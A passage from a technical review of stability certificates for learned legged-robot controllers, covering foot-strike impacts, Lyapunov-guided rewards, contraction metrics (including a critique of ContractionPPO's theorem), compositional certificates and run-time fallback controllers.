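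Suppose s is the square of a robot's speed just after a foot strike, each step adds 0.6 to it, and each strike then removes 30 per cent of the total. Then P(s) = 0.7(s + 0.6), with a fixed point at 1.4 and an eigenvalue of 0.7. If the robot also needs s above 0.5 to swing its body over the leading leg, it falls back whenever it starts slower than that. The eigenvalue is the same with or without this limit, so a useful certificate also needs a region of attraction.

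A trained policy may have no stable orbit. Young and Pugeault measured positive Lyapunov exponents in simulated walkers, and for such policies a proof could show at most that the state stays within bounds. Deployed policies also take speed and turning commands from an operator. Each command has its own orbit, and certificates for the separate orbits do not cover switching between them.

### Foot strikes

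When a foot lands, its velocity drops to zero almost at once. Models usually treat this as a jump. The state follows a differential equation until the foot reaches the ground, and a reset map then gives the state just after impact. Control theorists call such a system hybrid.

Jumps interfere with the usual decrease conditions. If two almost identical trajectories land a millisecond apart, then for that millisecond the foot has stopped in one and is still moving in the other, so the distance between the two states is large, however close they were before. The Poincaré map avoids this by comparing each trajectory at its own foot strike. But the map has no formula, and a proof has to enclose every possible impact.

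Madabushi, Harapanahalli and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots*, do this for a simplified walker that moves in a vertical plane. They start with an ellipsoid of states around the gait and compute a set that contains every trajectory from it. They then take all the states in this set where the foot hits the ground and apply the reset map. If every resulting state lies in the original ellipsoid, the robot can keep stepping without leaving the computed set. This proves invariance but not convergence to the gait, which they leave open. They used a tracking controller optimised to enlarge the set, not a policy learned by reinforcement learning. They report that sum-of-squares methods, the older approach, typically handle fewer than ten state variables. An early demonstration of those methods used a two-legged walker with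 four.

The proof also requires every trajectory to strike the ground cleanly, but real feet slide and bounce. *Stable Walking for Bipedal Locomotion under Foot-Slip via Virtual Nonholonomic Constraints* (2026) analyses a slipping gait as its own periodic orbit, assuming that such an orbit exists. In *HALO*, Werner, Esteban and colleagues (2026) study policies for a simulated G1 and two simpler robots. They remove impacts with sliding or repeated contact from their data, so their analysis does not apply to a robot that slips.

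### What the policy observes

Kushwaha and Biron note that most methods in their review assume a fully observed state, and list partial observability as an open problem. Lyapunov's theorem can still apply when some measurements are missing. If the policy receives only the joint angles, its action is still a function of the full state, though the angles may not provide enough information to stabilise the robot.

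Memory changes the problem because whatever the policy stores becomes part of the closed loop's state. RMA, a well-known method for quadrupeds, uses recent readings from the robot's own sensors to adapt to terrain and payload. A policy that stores ten earlier sets of twelve joint angles would add 120 variables to the 36 in the Go1's state. If the policy uses a camera, its actions also depend on lighting and on every object in view, so a proof needs a model of how each state of the robot and its surroundings produces an image.

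The policies studied by Werner and colleagues issue new commands 50 times a second, but a foot can land at any moment in between. The robot's next step therefore also depends on the current command and the time left until the next one, so two foot strikes with identical joint angles and velocities can lead to different next steps.

### Finding and verifying a certificate

Kushwaha and Biron say there are no systematic guidelines for choosing a Lyapunov function when deep networks are involved. Quadratic functions derived from a linear approximation are valid only in a small neighbourhood, and learned functions can collapse to trivial solutions.

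HALO tries to make the search easier by reducing the dimension. Werner and colleagues record the state just before each foot strike and train an encoder that compresses it to a few numbers, a decoder that reverses the compression, and a map from one compressed state to the next. They look for a Lyapunov function and a region of attraction in the compressed space, then decode the region. They report that the decoded region predicts which states the full robot recovers from, and that this holds for the humanoid too.

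HALO's theorem transfers stability from the compressed model to the full system only on an invariant surface that the encoder and decoder reproduce perfectly. The paper acknowledges that it assumes trajectories converge to this surface. Without that assumption, the full system can be unstable even when the compressed model is stable. For example, the line b = 0 is invariant under the system that sends (a, b) to (0.5a, 2b). A compressed model that keeps only a is stable, but any nonzero b doubles at every step. The regions HALO finds are therefore predictions that need testing rather than certificates.

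Verification is harder still. Kushwaha and Biron put the practical limit at six to eight state variables for grid-based verification and about twelve for counterexample-guided verification. They report learned certificates for 50 to 100 variables, which would be enough for either robot, but learning a certificate is much easier than proving that it holds. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) also note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that many verifiers handle only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks with piecewise linear activations, while the newest robot policies use transformers and diffusion models.

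### Rewards built from a control Lyapunov function

CLF-RL is a way of designing rewards that has produced walking policies for real humanoids outdoors. The designer chooses a control Lyapunov function V before training. This is a function for which, at every state, some action lowers V by at least a fraction λ. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the cost

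ℓ(x, u) = βV(x) + ρ max(0, V(x⁺) − (1 − λ)V(x)),

where β and ρ are positive weights. The second term penalises actions that lower V too slowly.

The stability proof is short. A controller that always achieves the required decrease never pays the second term, so its total discounted cost is at most CβV(x), with

C = 1/(1 − γ(1 − λ)).

The optimal value function J cannot exceed this. Since every action costs at least βV(x), J is at most C times the immediate cost. The test of Gaitsgory and colleagues requires this bound, and here C is below 1/(1 − γ) for every discount factor γ. By their formula, J then shrinks by at least a fraction λ at each step. Discounting therefore cannot make this optimal policy unstable, although it did for x⁺ = 2x + u with cost x² + u².

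The rewards used in actual training are less favourable because they also penalise control effort and replace βV with β(1 − e^(−V/σ²)), which levels off far from the target. Olkin and colleagues prove stability for these rewards under an extra condition. For x⁺ = 2x + u with V = x² and equal weights on state and control, the condition requires γ above 3/4 even close to the target, the same threshold as the earlier test. With γ = 0.99, λ = 0.05 and no penalty on control, it limits the region to V below 1.78σ².

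The results above apply to the optimal policy. For a trained policy, Olkin and colleagues show that if its action is always within a distance d of the optimal action, the state converges to a neighbourhood of the target whose size depends on d. The error must also be small enough to keep the state in the region where the theorem applies, a condition the published statement omits. For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u with actions between −1 and 1, an action error of 0.1 can shrink the region of attraction from |x| < 5 to |x| < 4.5.

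A high return does not give such a bound on d, because returns average over sampled trajectories. Two good policies can also choose opposite actions, as in pendulum swing-up.

A bound on cost would suit a trained policy better. By the error calculation of Gaitsgory and colleagues, the system remains stable if the chosen action always keeps ℓ + γJ(x⁺) within γλJ(x) of its minimum, or about 5 per cent of J for the values above. This bound allows a swing in either direction, and the system converges to the target itself because the permitted error shrinks with J. Checking the bound requires the optimal value function, which is not feasible to compute for a humanoid.

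Olkin and colleagues compared their bounds with numerically optimal controllers for a double integrator (a mass pushed along a line, with two state variables) and a cart-pole (four state variables). The trajectories obeyed the bounds, as expected if the theorems are correct. In their only comparison with a trained policy, they ran PPO on the double integrator and found no violations from 2,000 starting states.

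Olkin and colleagues then trained a G1 robot to follow a precomputed gait. The robot started from standing and approached the gait, and its error fell over successive foot strikes. This is good evidence that the reward works, but the theory does not explain the result yet. They say future work should account for foot strikes, stability about an orbit instead of a point, the random actions that PPO uses in training, and the limits of the policy network.

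### Contraction

Barbara and colleagues required their closed loops to be contracting, which means that all trajectories converge to one another exponentially. Contraction does not involve a target, so it helps when a robot's desired motion is hard to specify in advance.

To prove contraction in continuous time, let A(x) be the matrix of partial derivatives of the closed-loop dynamics. A small difference v between two trajectories changes at the rate A(x)v. Measure its squared length as vᵀM(x)v, where M(x) is a positive definite matrix called the contraction metric. This length shrinks at rate α or faster if

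AᵀM + MA + Ṁ + αM

has no positive eigenvalue at any state. The choice of metric can decide whether the proof works. In the system ȧ = −a + 4b, ḃ = −b, the ordinary distance between (0, 0) and (1, 1) grows at first. With M chosen so that the squared length is a² + 16b², every distance shrinks from the start.

Contraction requires any two trajectories to converge, but without a timed reference, two robots on the same gait half a step apart stay half a step apart. A walking robot can therefore be contracting only if it follows a timed reference or if the definition of contraction ignores differences along the orbit.

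### ContractionPPO

In *ContractionPPO*, Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026) train a Go1 robot with PPO and a second network that produces the contraction metric. Their main task is a handstand, which has a resting posture, so the objection about gaits does not apply. They call the result certified reinforcement learning.

The certificate assumes smooth dynamics, which is plausible during a handstand only while the supporting feet do not lift or slip. It also assumes that bounds on the dynamics and on the slopes of both networks are known, and that the robot never leaves the region explored in training. The metric's state includes the robot's position, which the policy does not observe. On a level floor, a shift in position therefore persists, as it does for the simulated walkers, so the full contraction condition cannot hold.

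Training does not enforce the full condition either. It computes the error e between the state and a reference, sets V = eᵀMe, and penalises states where V falls too slowly, with a weight of 0.01. Each sample tests only one direction of error, but contraction requires the error to shrink in every direction. Part of the reference is the policy's own joint command, so the error can also shrink because the command moves towards the robot's state. Zinage and colleagues do not run a verifier on the trained networks, but rely on a theorem meant to extend the condition to the whole region.

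That theorem has a sign error. It bounds the largest eigenvalue of the matrix above, after rescaling by M, by a sum of magnitudes minus α. The matrix contains +αM, so α should be added, but the sign changes from plus to minus during the proof. As printed, the bound becomes easier to satisfy as the required convergence rate α increases. For example, for ẋ = x − x³ on the interval from −2 to 2 with M = 1, the magnitudes add up to 22, so α = 23 passes the test even though positive states converge to 1 and negative ones to −1. With the correct sign, the bound can never be negative, because it adds magnitudes and so ignores any damping. The theorem therefore cannot certify any policy, and the evidence for ContractionPPO is experimental.

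The experiments favour the method, though the paper gives two sets of failure rates for the handstand on a moving platform. Its table covers 2,500 episodes.

| Method | Failures in the table | Failures in the text |
|---|---|---|
| ContractionPPO | 0% | 10% |
| RMA | 20% | 38% |
| PPO | 99% | 89% |
| TumblerNet | 100% | 100% |
| ContractionPPO with a fixed metric | 100% | – |

ContractionPPO is clearly best in both versions. The failure of the fixed metric suggests that learning M matters, as in the two-variable example. On hardware, the Go1 held its handstand within a circle of radius 0.8 metres in winds of up to 9.6 metres a second, although it had not trained with wind. Testing contraction would instead mean starting the robot from different postures and measuring whether its motions converge.

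### Scaling through structure

The best evidence that certificates can scale comes from systems made of many similar parts. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each part i its own function Vᵢ and require

Vᵢ(xᵢ⁺) ≤ the sum of γᵢⱼVⱼ(xⱼ) over i and its neighbours, plus a term for disturbances,

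where the weights γᵢⱼ for each i add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, the largest Vᵢ falls by at least 10 per cent a step without disturbances, however many parts there are. Each check involves only one part and its neighbours, and parts in equivalent positions can share a check.

Zhou and colleagues verified simulated platoons of 50 vehicles, formations of 20 drones and power networks with 50 inverters, which they modeled with 100, 120 and 150 state variables respectively. Verification took 41 seconds for ten vehicles and 47 seconds for 50. Training and verifying all 50 vehicles separately did not finish within four hours.

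The method changes the policy if it lacks the property to be certified. Under a large, slow disturbance, the platoon's original reinforcement learning policy amplified speed errors by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next, so no certificate could have covered it. The retrained policy kept the factor at 0.993.

Zhou and colleagues and Werner and colleagues expect structure to make large systems tractable. Kushwaha and Biron also call certificates built from local parts a promising direction. It is uncertain whether this extends to legged robots. Vehicles in a platoon affect mainly their neighbours, whereas all the legs of a robot push on the same body, so the weights may not add up to less than 1. The proof also needs a known Lipschitz constant for the true dynamics, and a model with jumps at foot strikes has no such constant.

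### Testing and fallback controllers

Manganaris and colleagues expect verification research to give up some of its strong guarantees in exchange for scale and weaker assumptions. They think the most feasible approach to long tasks in uncertain surroundings is to combine probabilistic guarantees over short periods with monitoring while the robot runs. They do not reject proofs. Their forecast fits legged robots better than the hope of one certificate for the whole policy.

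Simulation makes it practical to run three million trials, which nobody can do on hardware. Zinage and colleagues trained with 4,096 simulated robots in parallel. At real-time speed, that many robots could complete three million 20-second trials in about four hours. If none failed, then by the 3/N rule the failure rate would be below one in a million with 95 per cent confidence, but only for the simulator's model of contact and the conditions sampled.

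A fallback controller can prevent some failures that testing misses. On the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, the clipped policy −0.7x keeps any state that starts between −4.9 and 4.9 within that range. A monitor can let any learned policy act as long as the predicted next state is in the range, and otherwise apply the clipped policy. The state then never leaves the range, whatever the learned policy does. The proof covers only the monitor, the fallback and the plant's model, and it guarantees convergence only if the fallback eventually takes over permanently.

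Kushwaha and Biron recommend combining a strict filter at run time with softer penalties during training. They estimate that filters with hand-designed safety certificates work for systems with up to 20 or 30 state variables, which is fewer than the Go1 has. They also warn that a backup scheme depends on the quality of the backup controller and adds components that can fail.

For legged robots, the backup controller is the difficult part. A quadruped with all four feet on the ground can often stop where it stands, but a humanoid in mid-step cannot, so its backup controller has to place the next foot correctly. Proving that it does so involves the same problems with impacts and high dimension as certifying the walking policy.
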